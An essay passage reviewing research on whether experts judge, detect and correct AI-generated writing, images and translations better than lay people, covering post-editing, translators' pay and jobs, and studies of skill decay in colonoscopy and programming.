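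| | Experts chose the human text | Lay readers chose the human text | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better written, AI only prompted | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 |
| Better written, AI fine-tuned | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 |
| Closer to the author's style, AI only prompted | 72.0% | 52.7% | 19.3 |
| Closer to the author's style, AI fine-tuned | 18.9% | 20.0% | −1.1 |

The experts strongly preferred human writing when the AI worked from instructions alone, but they preferred the AI's writing in 62% of pairs after the model was fine-tuned.

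The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although Wallace was famous for them. Experts wrote more and pointed to particular lines. Two experts who compared the same imitations of Annie Ernaux both objected that one passage explained too much and praised the other for the narrator's short remark that she didn't know what yogurt was.

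*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an overlapping experiment with the same 28 experts but 516 lay readers, so it is not independent confirmation. It measures agreement between judges using kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. For judgments of writing quality, kappa among the experts was 0.41 when the AI was only prompted and 0.67 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among lay readers. Knowing which of two drafts one lay reader thought was better would therefore help a writer very little in predicting another's choice.

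The two papers differ on whether fine-tuning closed the gap between experts and lay readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning. A clear difference remained in the larger experiment, where a lay reader had an estimated 70% chance of preferring the fine-tuned AI's writing and an expert had a 58% chance. Sample size probably explains the conflict. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 6.7-point gap amounts to six pairs out of 90, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, while the larger experiment drew on 10,920 individual judgements. Fine-tuning most likely narrowed the gap a lot without closing it.

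### What a smaller gap means for expertise

The gap between how often experts and lay readers prefer human text can shrink even if experts judge as well as before. Suppose an expert always picks the better of two texts and a lay reader picks at random. If the human text is better in 80 of 100 pairs, the expert picks it 80 times and the lay reader about 50 times, a gap of about 30 points. If a stronger model then writes the better text in half the pairs, both pick the human text about 50 times and the gap vanishes, although the expert still picks the better text every time and the lay reader only about half the time.

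The experts' rising agreement fits this explanation. They seem to have kept applying a shared standard, which the AI's passages met more often after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had left the experts unable to see any difference in quality, they would probably have agreed less often.

Fine-tuning removed something that had put the experts off. Their preferences moved by 45 points, and the lay readers' by only 13. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but just 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the passages that Pangram rated as most machine-like. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards, so most of what the experts disliked remains unidentified.

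An editor who mainly strikes out clichés will have less to do as models improve. Getting rid of clichés is already cheap, since training GPT-4o on one author's books and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81. But the training relied on books by some of the world's best writers, and neither paper tested whether newer models can match the result from instructions alone.

The contest also favoured the AI in some ways. The writers had to imitate someone else for $75 a passage, and one said afterwards that he had treated it as paid work with limited time. The 450-word passages were also too short to test whether a writer can sustain a plot, and an experienced editor might have much more to correct there.

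### Whether preferring the AI's text is a mistake

Earlier experiments on AI writing gave conflicting results. In one, ordinary readers preferred AI poems to Shakespeare's, while in another, critics ranked the novelist Patricio Pron's stories above GPT-4's. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, suggested that the results differed because the readers wanted different things. They measured 17 features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and changes of mood, in 1,471 stories that 101 readers had judged in five earlier studies. They then trained a statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer, and grouped readers by the features that mattered most in their models.

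The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, cared about readability and rich vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to how a story developed its themes and emotions. However, the lay readers and the critics had judged different stories using different questionnaires, so the groups may partly reflect the stories. Only 13 of the 101 readers were critics or professional writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment is better evidence of a difference in taste, because experts and lay readers read the same passages.

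If the difference is a matter of taste, a lay reader isn't wrong to prefer the easier passage. A publisher of popular thrillers might do well to follow lay readers' preferences. The experts' agreement doesn't prove them right either, since they had similar training. One of the writers compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" with the effect of MFA programmes on their students.

Calling a choice a mistake makes more sense when it breaks a standard the person accepts. One expert admitted that she had been looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that she had passed over more distinctive writing, so she may have chosen wrongly by her own standard.

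Supervisors usually work to a standard that someone else has set. In *Creative Expertise and Generative AI in Visual Design Practice* (Matthews, Nairn and colleagues, 2026), five designers who also teach design spent ten days using generative tools to name and brand a cereal made from an invented grain, Nord Grain Zero. One tool treated "Zero" as meaning zero calories and produced advertising copy that would have broken New Zealand's health regulations. The copy was wrong however well it read, so experiments that measure only which text people prefer can't show how often people would let such an error through.

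### How writers reacted to having chosen the AI's work

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their 28 writers and told them which passages AI had written. One writer, who had thought she could recognise AI prose, was "pretty horrified". Another, who had been confident in her imitation of Roxane Gay, began to doubt her "own grasp over language". A third said she would have to run all her students' work through AI checkers, although, judging by Pangram's results, these would probably miss most text from fine-tuned models. Several decided that the value of writing lay more in the process and what the writer learns from it than in the polish of the result.

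Before the interviews, the researchers gave each writer a list of 15 comparisons. In ten, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. The list left out every comparison in which the human passage had won. Since experts had overwhelmingly preferred human writing to the prompted AI's, a fair sample would have been less alarming. The interviews are good evidence of how writers react to repeated losses to AI, but weak evidence of how well they judge writing.

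Confidence still matters because supervisors, like Bainbridge's plant operators, sometimes have to overrule the machine. A writer who no longer trusts her judgment might notice an odd sentence and leave it unchanged. Nobody tested whether the writers judged differently after the interviews.

### Recognising AI-made text

People can become very good at recognising AI prose without formal training. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked people to distinguish magazine and newspaper articles from AI versions with the same headlines. Five participants often used AI for writing or editing, and four rarely or never did. When the AI versions were by GPT-4o, the frequent users identified 92.7% of them and mislabelled about 3% of the human articles as AI. The others identified 56.7% and mislabelled about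 half of the human articles, little better than guessing. They were nearly as confident as the frequent users (4.0 against 4.4 on a five-point scale).

The inexperienced group treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than people, though it makes fewer. Frequent users knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused. Nobody had taught them this or told them which of their answers were right. Their success supports the Enthusiast's claim in Saharan and colleagues' paper that people can learn to supervise a tool by using it, at least as far as learning its typical patterns.

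That knowledge can go out of date. One frequent user took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. This person caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer model (since replaced by OpenAI) with a more informal style, and none after the team told it how to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The other four still did well after both changes, and a majority vote of the five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

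People can also recognise AI writing without noticing everything odd about it. Nearly two thirds of the GPT-4o articles mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five frequent users noticed the names. Recognising that an article is AI-written doesn't show whether it is true, and Russell and colleagues did not investigate factual accuracy.

### Recognising AI-made images

Training in art seems to help people identify AI images. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) showed people a mixture of human art and AI images in seven styles. Lay people identified the source correctly 59% of the time and professional artists 75%. Thirteen artists whom the team chose for their experience at identifying AI images scored 83%. The 3,803 professionals had volunteered through social media, so they may have been unusually interested in the problem. Hive, a commercial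 detection program, scored 98%.

The best artists used their knowledge of materials. When one picture showed white strokes over dark quills, they knew it couldn't have been painted in watercolour, which is transparent. In a supposed sketch, they found lines that neither pencil nor charcoal would make. This is close to diagnosis, because the artists could explain what was wrong and why. Someone could learn these facts from a book, but a person who has tried to paint white over a dark wash will probably remember that the white doesn't cover it.

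The artists' advantage was not smallest with the generators that fooled lay people most often, which suggests that artists could spot more than crude faults. The generators were all early 2024 versions that their makers have since updated or replaced.

| Generator | AI images that lay people caught | AI images that professional artists caught | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 60.6% | 67.6% | 7.0 |
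| Midjourney v6 | 50.0% | 61.5% | 11.5 |
| Versions of Stable Diffusion XL from CivitAI | 66.8% | 83.6% | 16.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 67.6% | 84.4% | 16.9 |
| Adobe Firefly | 51.2% | 75.4% | 24.2 |

Lay people were about equally good at identifying images from Firefly and Midjourney, but professional artists did much better with Firefly's. The artists' advantage therefore depended on the kind of faults in a generator's images as well as how obvious they were, so it is hard to predict whether artists will keep it as generators improve. Ha and colleagues expected that they would, because knowledge of a medium is difficult to extract from finished pictures. But a later model could learn that watercolours never show white over dark without learning why.

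Looking for faults can also mislead experts. The thirteen experienced artists wrongly labelled 21% of the human art as AI. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, for example, they took the slightly misplaced shadow of a window latch for a machine's mistake. The study also included 40 AI images that people had partly painted over, much as P2 works on her generated backgrounds. Artists often classed these as AI-made, so the repainting had not removed all the signs of AI.

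### Instructing a generator and choosing from its output

Artists are slightly better than lay people at instructing an image generator. Eisenmann and colleagues recruited 50 professional artists with an average of 22 years' experience and 49 lay people with similar education and first languages. Everyone used Stable Diffusion XL Turbo, a fast model that newer generators have since overtaken. In four tasks, they saw a picture and had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words that would reproduce it. In four others, they had to produce an image as different as possible from the original, using a prompt that began with a fixed description of the original subject.

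Software then scored how alike the pictures were, with 1 meaning identical. The artists' copies scored about 0.03 higher than the lay people's, and the pictures they meant to make different scored about 0.02 lower. Being an artist explained only about 3% of the variation in scores for copying and 1% for the other task. GPT-4o, which wrote prompts for the same tasks, matched the artists at copying and on average beat both groups at producing something different, though people made the best individual images. Two decades of practice seem to have given the artists little advantage at writing a single short prompt.

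The generator made four pictures from each prompt, and participants picked the one that best suited the task. Artists chose no better than lay people (p = 0.71, so chance could easily account for any difference). But the four pictures were nearly the same, with average similarity scores of 0.93 in the copying task and 0.91 in the other, so the result is little evidence about whether artists are better at judging images.

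The experiment also used software to determine which picture was best, so an artist who preferred a slightly less similar picture because it was better composed would have lost marks. Nobody could revise a prompt after seeing the result, so the experiment left out most of what supervisors do.

### Correcting AI prose and pictures

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) comes closest to testing how people correct AI work, but it had no lay participants. In the study, 18 trained writers edited 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all of which newer models have since superseded. The writers highlighted each weak phrase or sentence, rewrote it and labelled the fault. They made 8,035 edits, or about one for every 27 words, even though the prompts had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language. None of the three models wrote noticeably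 better than the others.

The labels came from an earlier stage, in which eight writers had described faults in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into seven types:

- cliché
- needless explanation
- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- lack of detail
- awkward wording
- inconsistent tense

The 18 writers found a fault outside this list only ten times, so trained writers seem to share a vocabulary for what is wrong with AI prose.

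Identifying a fault in AI-made work is often easier than fixing it. In one example, an AI paragraph described a father and daughter arriving at a restaurant amid a hum of conversation and clinking chopsticks. An editor replaced these stock details with the fact that the two had been eating there for two years, since the girl's mother died. Many readers might notice that the original was bland, but the editor also had to invent a reason for the dinner.

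Expert judges preferred the writers' edits to the AI edits, and the AI edits to the unedited paragraphs. To produce the AI edits, the researchers gave a model examples of the writers' corrections and asked it to find and rewrite weak passages. A tool can therefore do some of its own correction, although this one needed examples from experts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' editing experiment had no lay editors, so it can't show how much the writers' training helped. The writers also knew they were editing AI text, and may have found more fault with it than they would have with a colleague's draft. In a better test, lay people would edit the same paragraphs, and readers who didn't know who had edited each version would compare the results.

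The five designers with the cereal brief had trouble correcting faults they could plainly see. They asked for grain-coloured cereal loops and kept getting rainbow-coloured ones. When a tool fixed one part of a picture, it often changed another part that had been fine. One designer spent more than fifteen minutes asking for a simple halo on a logo, then gave up and accepted a worse version. Several generated the pieces separately and assembled them by hand in Photoshop or Illustrator. In *Expert Eyes, Machine Hands*, an earlier round of the same project, one designer drew the lettering for a drinks can himself because the generator never got it right.

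These designers were studying their own work under rules that made them try AI first, so they may have struggled with tools they would normally have abandoned sooner. Even so, all five said they had become complacent and settled for adequate results. Matthews and colleagues report that many of them accepted work they thought would normally fail an internal review. The designers could see that it fell short, but fixing the last faults took more time and patience than they were willing to give.

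## Translators who correct machine drafts

Translators have supervised machines for longer than most creative workers. Years before ChatGPT, agencies were sending them machine drafts to correct, a task known as post-editing, instead of asking them to translate from scratch. Post-editing is a useful case because anyone who reads both languages can check a translation against the original, so researchers can agree on what counts as an error more easily than they can with a story or a drawing.

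### Correcting one sentence

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, collected 3,456 examples that most leading translation models get wrong. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all made the same mistake when they translated this English sentence into Czech:

| Stage | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Source | The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record. |
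| Machine draft | Dvě nové zdravotní sestry sdílejí světový rekord mužů na 100 m. |
| What the draft means | The two new female nurses share the men's 100 m world record. |
| Minimal repair | Dva noví zdravotníci sdílejí světový rekord mužů na 100 m. |

The Czech draft is fluent, but its word for "nurses", *sestry*, means female nurses, and people who hold a men's record must be men. The post-editor compares the Czech with the English to check that each part of the meaning is there. She replaces the noun with *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. She then has to change "two" and "new", which take the noun's gender in Czech. If the next sentence describes what the nurses did yesterday, its verb will need a masculine ending too.

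Someone who read only the Czech might notice that women were holding a men's record. But she couldn't tell whether the nurses' gender or the record was wrong, and she might wrongly change it to a women's record. To find the cause, she would need the source and enough English to understand it.

### Who noticed the errors of earlier systems

In 2018, Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Bilingual crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, had rated the translations one sentence at a time, and their scores for the machine and human translations did not differ significantly. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) had professional translators judge the same translations, some as single sentences and others as whole articles.

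On single sentences, the professionals thought the machine conveyed the meaning better 50% of the time and the human translator 41% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. On whole articles, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%. One article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine gave it three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". Even a skilled rater who saw only one of those sentences could not have known that the name kept changing.

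In a follow-up, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) asked two professional translators and three language-technology researchers without translation training to rank one human and two machine translations of 299 sentences. The researchers were native Chinese speakers who worked in an English-speaking country. On a scale calculated from the rankings, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of the better machine translation, while the researchers put it only 0.38 ahead, a gap that could be due to chance. The professionals also agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13), though neither group's agreement was high. This suggests that knowing both languages is not enough to judge translations well, but with only five raters, one careful person could account for the difference.

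Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger comparison using translations from a 2020 contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which tests systems every year. Professional translators marked every error they found in ten versions of each text, some by people and some by machines. A major error cost five points, most minor ones cost one, and a trivial punctuation slip cost 0.1. Other professionals and a group of crowd workers scored the same translations from 0 to 6. These are the resulting ranks for two human translations from Chinese into English and for the machine system that the professionals liked best:

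| | Professionals, marking errors | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Original contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 1 | 1 | 2 | not rated |
| Human B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 (last) |
| VolcTrans | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The contest's crowd workers had ranked a professional's translation last, behind eight machines. But they never saw the Chinese original and compared each translation with another English version instead. The two columns for the 0–6 scale test expertise more fairly, because both groups used the same scale. The crowd's average scores were all within 0.28 points of each other, so its ranking may be little better than noise, which is a problem if a client relies on it.

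Untrained raters also seemed to penalise freer translation. In the English-to-German part of the study, one human version was deliberately paraphrased to change as much of the wording and structure as possible. Professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine, while crowd workers ranked it fifth and the contest's own raters ranked it tenth. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. A publisher that relied on such raters would push its translators towards the kind of wording that machines produced.

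### Expert evaluation of newer systems

These results describe systems from 2017 to 2020, several generations behind today's. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that human translations were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that they were in the top group for only 6 of 15, and that the best system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the other models in 14 pairs.

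Machines have clearly closed much of the gap, but differences in the languages, texts or raters could explain part of the change. In the 2025 contest, translators or linguists rated only six of the 16 language pairs. Bilingual crowd workers with a good record on the platform Toloka rated another six, and a mixed group that included researchers, students and employees of an AI company rated the other four. If crowd workers still miss what they missed in 2020, some of the human translations may have deserved a higher ranking.

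Zouhar and colleagues have the best recent evidence that raters miss errors. They asked 22 people fluent in both languages to mark errors in translations of 317 of their examples and score each translation out of 100. The raters scored the same translations again with a short list of what to check, such as whether the nurses were men.

| | Score without the list | Score with the list |
|---|---|---|
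| Human translation | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gap | 4.4 | 22.7 |

The gap grew fivefold although the translations had not changed. The raters evidently knew enough to recognise many of these faults but had not noticed them or had not thought they mattered. Some may also have deferred to the list, which came from the human translator. Because contributors picked sentences that machines translate badly, the scores don't show how often Gemini makes such mistakes in an ordinary news article.

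The models had a similar weakness. On average, they met all the requirements on the list for 7.3% of the examples. That rose to 89.8% when they saw the list before translating, but only to 13.0% when they had to write their own. Some lists nearly gave away the answer, but the figures suggest that most of the difficulty lies in noticing what could go wrong. A translator who knows that "nurses" is easy to mistranslate can get a correct sentence from almost any current model.

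AI models now do much of the evaluation of translations in place of people. *Hy-MT3* (2026) tested its AI judge against ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the judge outscored seven of them. But automated scoring can fail in ways that no human reader would. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used two common scoring programs to pick the best of many machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. For 51 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, the programs picked a Russian translation, because they gave fluent text high scores without checking which language it was in.

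Ten of the language pairs in the 2026 contest had no human translation for comparison, so Kanojia and colleagues were building substitutes from machine output. Where people did take part, at least one automated judge ranked post-edited translations far above human translations from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports average ranks of 1.3 and 13.3, respectively. Perhaps a post-edited machine draft is better than a person's own draft. The judge might also rank wording higher when it is close to what a machine would write, and the paper leaves that question to human evaluators.

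### Counting creative departures

Error counts are a better measure of quality for a legal contract than for a novel. Literary texts got the highest human scores of any type in the 2025 contest, but Kocmi and colleagues warned that people looking for errors may give a high score to an error-free translation that loses the author's voice. *Exploring Document-Level Literary Machine Translation with Parallel Paragraphs from World Literature* (2022) found that professional literary translators preferred published human translations to Google Translate 84% of the time, and that the automatic scores available at the time did not reflect their preferences.

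In *Creativity in Translation* (2022), Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral tried to measure creativity directly. Professionals translated a Kurt Vonnegut story from English into Catalan and Dutch, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a machine draft. The story's title, "2BR02B", is a telephone number that sounds in English like "to be or naught to be", so a translator who copies it loses the pun.

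The researchers marked places like this in the source, where a translator has to solve a problem and can't simply follow the original. They called them units of creative potential. Reviewers then decided whether each translation had reproduced the original wording or departed from it, for example by using a different image or making a vague phrase more specific. They also gave penalty points for errors and credits for especially good solutions. The score is

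100 × (creative departures / units − (penalty points − credits) / words in the source).

Suppose a story has 2,500 words and 100 units. A translator who works from scratch departs creatively at 40 units and has 50 penalty points after credits, so she scores 100 × (0.40 − 0.02) = 38. A post-editor departs at 25 units and has 25 penalty points, so he scores 100 × (0.25 − 0.01) = 24. Here, halving the penalty points raises the score by 1, while the extra departures raise it by 15. The measure therefore heavily favours translators who make more creative departures, and a publisher who cared more about accuracy could reasonably weight it differently.

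In one study, every reviewer scored translations from scratch highest, post-edited machine drafts second and raw machine output last. The reviewers thought the post-edited versions were often unfit to publish. Only a few translators took part. The machine system was also much weaker than current ones, so the size of the difference is out of date.

Ordinary readers noticed less than the reviewers did. In the pair's earlier experiment, *The Impact of Post-Editing and Machine Translation on Creativity and Reading Experience* (2020), 88 Catalan readers rated the raw machine version of a story worse, but their ratings of the post-edited and from-scratch versions did not differ significantly. For *To Be or Not to Be* (2024), 223 people read versions of the Vonnegut story. Catalan readers found the translation from scratch more engaging, but Dutch readers gave higher scores to the post-edited one.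 A Dutch publisher of such a story might see no commercial reason to pay for the version that the reviewers considered more creative.

### How a draft anchors the person who corrects it

The repaired sentence about the nurses still contains *sdílejí*, the literal Czech for "share". The person who contributed the example translated it from scratch and wrote *společně drží*, "jointly hold". A post-editor has little reason to make that change, because nothing is wrong with *sdílejí*. She asks whether the draft is acceptable, while someone translating from scratch has to ask how a Czech speaker would put it. Over a whole book, hundreds of acceptable phrases can survive that she would never have chosen.

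*Post-editese* (2019) found that, in five translation directions, post-edited machine translations had simpler vocabulary than translations from scratch and stayed closer to the source language. *Machine Translation of Novels in the Age of Transformer* (2020) describes an experiment by Moorkens and colleagues in which six professionals translated a literary text from English into Catalan. The translators worked faster when they corrected a neural machine draft, but said they preferred to start from scratch because they felt freer to be creative.

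The effect of anchoring depends on the draft. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same mistake about the nurses' sex, but its draft already said *společně drží*, so a post-editor who changed only the gender would have kept the better verb. As drafts improve, anchoring should do less harm to the quality of individual sentences. But if many translators start from the same model's draft, anchoring may still make their work more alike, as AI story ideas did for writers.

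Anchoring also affects whether errors get corrected. Läubli and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Castilho and colleagues in which crowd workers rated machine translations higher than professionals did and changed very little when asked to correct them. The crowd workers may not have seen the problems, or they may have noticed awkward sentences but lacked the translation ability to improve them.

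### What post-editing pays

Agencies pay less for post-editing because they expect it to be quick. According to the 2026 Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation*, one large agency cut the rate it offered the Czech subtitler Petr Čermoch from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut rates per word by about half.

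If a subtitler needed ten minutes to translate one minute of video, she earned $30 an hour at the old rate of $5 per minute of video. At $1.50, she would have to finish a minute of video every three minutes to earn the same. In that time she would have to watch the scene, read the original and the machine draft, and fix any errors.

Some translators say that the work is also harder. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, estimated that checking a draft properly was two or three times as hard as translating, because he had to examine two texts at once. Yet the Financial Times describes what remains of the job as routine and less specialised. These accounts can both be true, because a thorough check takes great skill, but an agency that pays for three minutes gets a quick one, which less experienced people can do. Many experienced translators told the newsletter that they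 refuse post-editing work and that less skilled people are replacing them. Some clients now publish machine translations without any human check.

These accounts come from interviews, mostly with people who have lost income. Surveys by translators' associations may also overrepresent them. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union, 36% of the translators who responded said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income.

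In a 2025 study, the economists Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after the Google Translate app launched in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more, and a statistical method for separating cause from coincidence supported the link. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) puts the estimated shortfall at about 28,000 positions. These are mostly jobs that were never created, since the profession was still growing for much of the period. This may be why Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) reported that translation apps had not reduced job postings for language professionals.

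The Financial Times reports that translators and interpreters' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and that their typical pay has fallen below the average for the whole economy. New translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In Autor and Thompson's terms, the machine took over the expert task, which their theory predicts will lower pay and increase employment. Translators' pay did fall, but their numbers did not grow, perhaps because clients can often use the draft as it is.

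### Students, and whether translators now miss more errors

A translation student who mainly post-edits gets plenty of practice comparing two texts but little practice phrasing things herself. It is unclear whether this makes her a worse post-editor, because no study appears to have followed students who learned mainly by post-editing and compared them with students who learned by translating.

The closest evidence concerns how well students correct drafts. In *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-Editing by Student Translators* (2019), Masaru Yamada compared Japanese university students who corrected drafts from Google's neural system with students who had corrected drafts from an older kind of system. The newer drafts were better and needed fewer changes, but students had more trouble correcting the remaining errors because they looked more like human mistakes. Yamada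 concluded that correcting such drafts takes nearly the same ability as translating. If that is right, courses that replace translation exercises with correction exercises would remove practice that students need to correct drafts well.

Nobody appears to have measured whether translators have become worse at finding errors over time. Läubli's and Freitag's experiments each compared professionals with other people at a single point in time, and they used different translators and machine translation systems, so comparing their results wouldn't show whether skill has changed. Reports that post-edited work has got worse don't establish a decline in skill either, because translators now have less time and many experienced ones have left.

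The annual contest already has part of what such a measurement needs. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues had all the raters for a given language pair mark the same set of control texts. The organisers could invite the same professionals back each year, give them new texts with planted errors of equal difficulty, and allow the same amount of time. They would also need to record how much each person had translated from scratch that year. If post-editing erodes the ability to find errors, those who had translated the least should, over the years, come to find fewer of the planted errors than the others.

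## Whether using AI weakens skill or prevents it from forming

Researchers in medicine, programming, law and education have let people use AI for a while, then taken it away and tested how well they work alone. No one has yet run a longer version that tests the same translators year after year.

Researchers can detect skill decay by tracking an experienced person's scores over time, but to detect missed learning they have to compare beginners who used the tool with similar beginners who didn't. Suppose two beginners each score 40 out of 100 on a drawing test. A year later, the one who used a generator scores 50 and the one who drew by hand scores 65. Both have improved, but the first may have missed 15 points' worth of learning, which researchers couldn't tell from her scores alone.

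### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel done mainly to find adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer). *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using software in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

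Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The margin of error for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. The patients' ages don't seem to explain the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, a gap of 20.8 percentage points. To account for the whole 6.0-point drop, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points (6.0 ÷ 20.8 = 0.29). The median age fell only from 62 to 59, and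 the drop remained after the team adjusted for age and sex.

Differences that nobody recorded are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the team had no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names seasonal variation as another possible difference.

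When the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less skilled and the software made up for only part of the decline. But the figures would look the same if the doctors were as skilled as before and the new patients had fewer adenomas. Data from similar centres without the software over the same months would have helped show which explanation was right.

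Even if the software caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. Patients would suffer either way, but a doctor can probably recover her attention much faster than a lost skill.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

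A Norwegian trial is consistent with a temporary lapse in skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The trial measured how often they found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 mm or more.

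| | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp hardly changed between the first and last phases, though the estimate allows for anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, lies outside that range. But the two studies measured different things, and six doctors is a small group. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may wear off once people work without AI again.

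Pedersen's team had expected the gains from using the software to last. But for the less experienced doctors, most of the apparent gain in the last phase disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The trial therefore offers no good evidence that the software taught them anything. It also can't show that they missed out on learning, because it included no similar doctors who trained without the software.

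Skills may take years to decay noticeably. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had relied on an automated system (not AI) for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* Their situation is closer than any of the colonoscopy studies to that of an illustrator who stops drawing for ten years, although the accountants' tasks were routine and an illustrator's would not be.

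### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at Anthropic, directly tested whether using AI prevents skill from forming in a trial published in 2026. They recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

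The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code.

This result bears closely on supervision because the people who had written the code themselves were better at finding the causes of faults. The studies of art students and basketball players didn't test this. Shen and Tamkin think these people did better because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them, much as the illustrator who repaints a wall discovers why her figure got lost. But a faulty drawing doesn't stop or print an error message, as a faulty program often does. The quiz also came minutes after a single short task, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later.

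People can also do good work with AI and learn nothing from it. In a trial with 573 participants, described in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at the Boston Consulting Group access to ChatGPT, and training in it, for data science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT did better than a control group on all three tasks, but when they later answered technical questions without it, they did no better or worse than the control group.

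### Fractions and school exams

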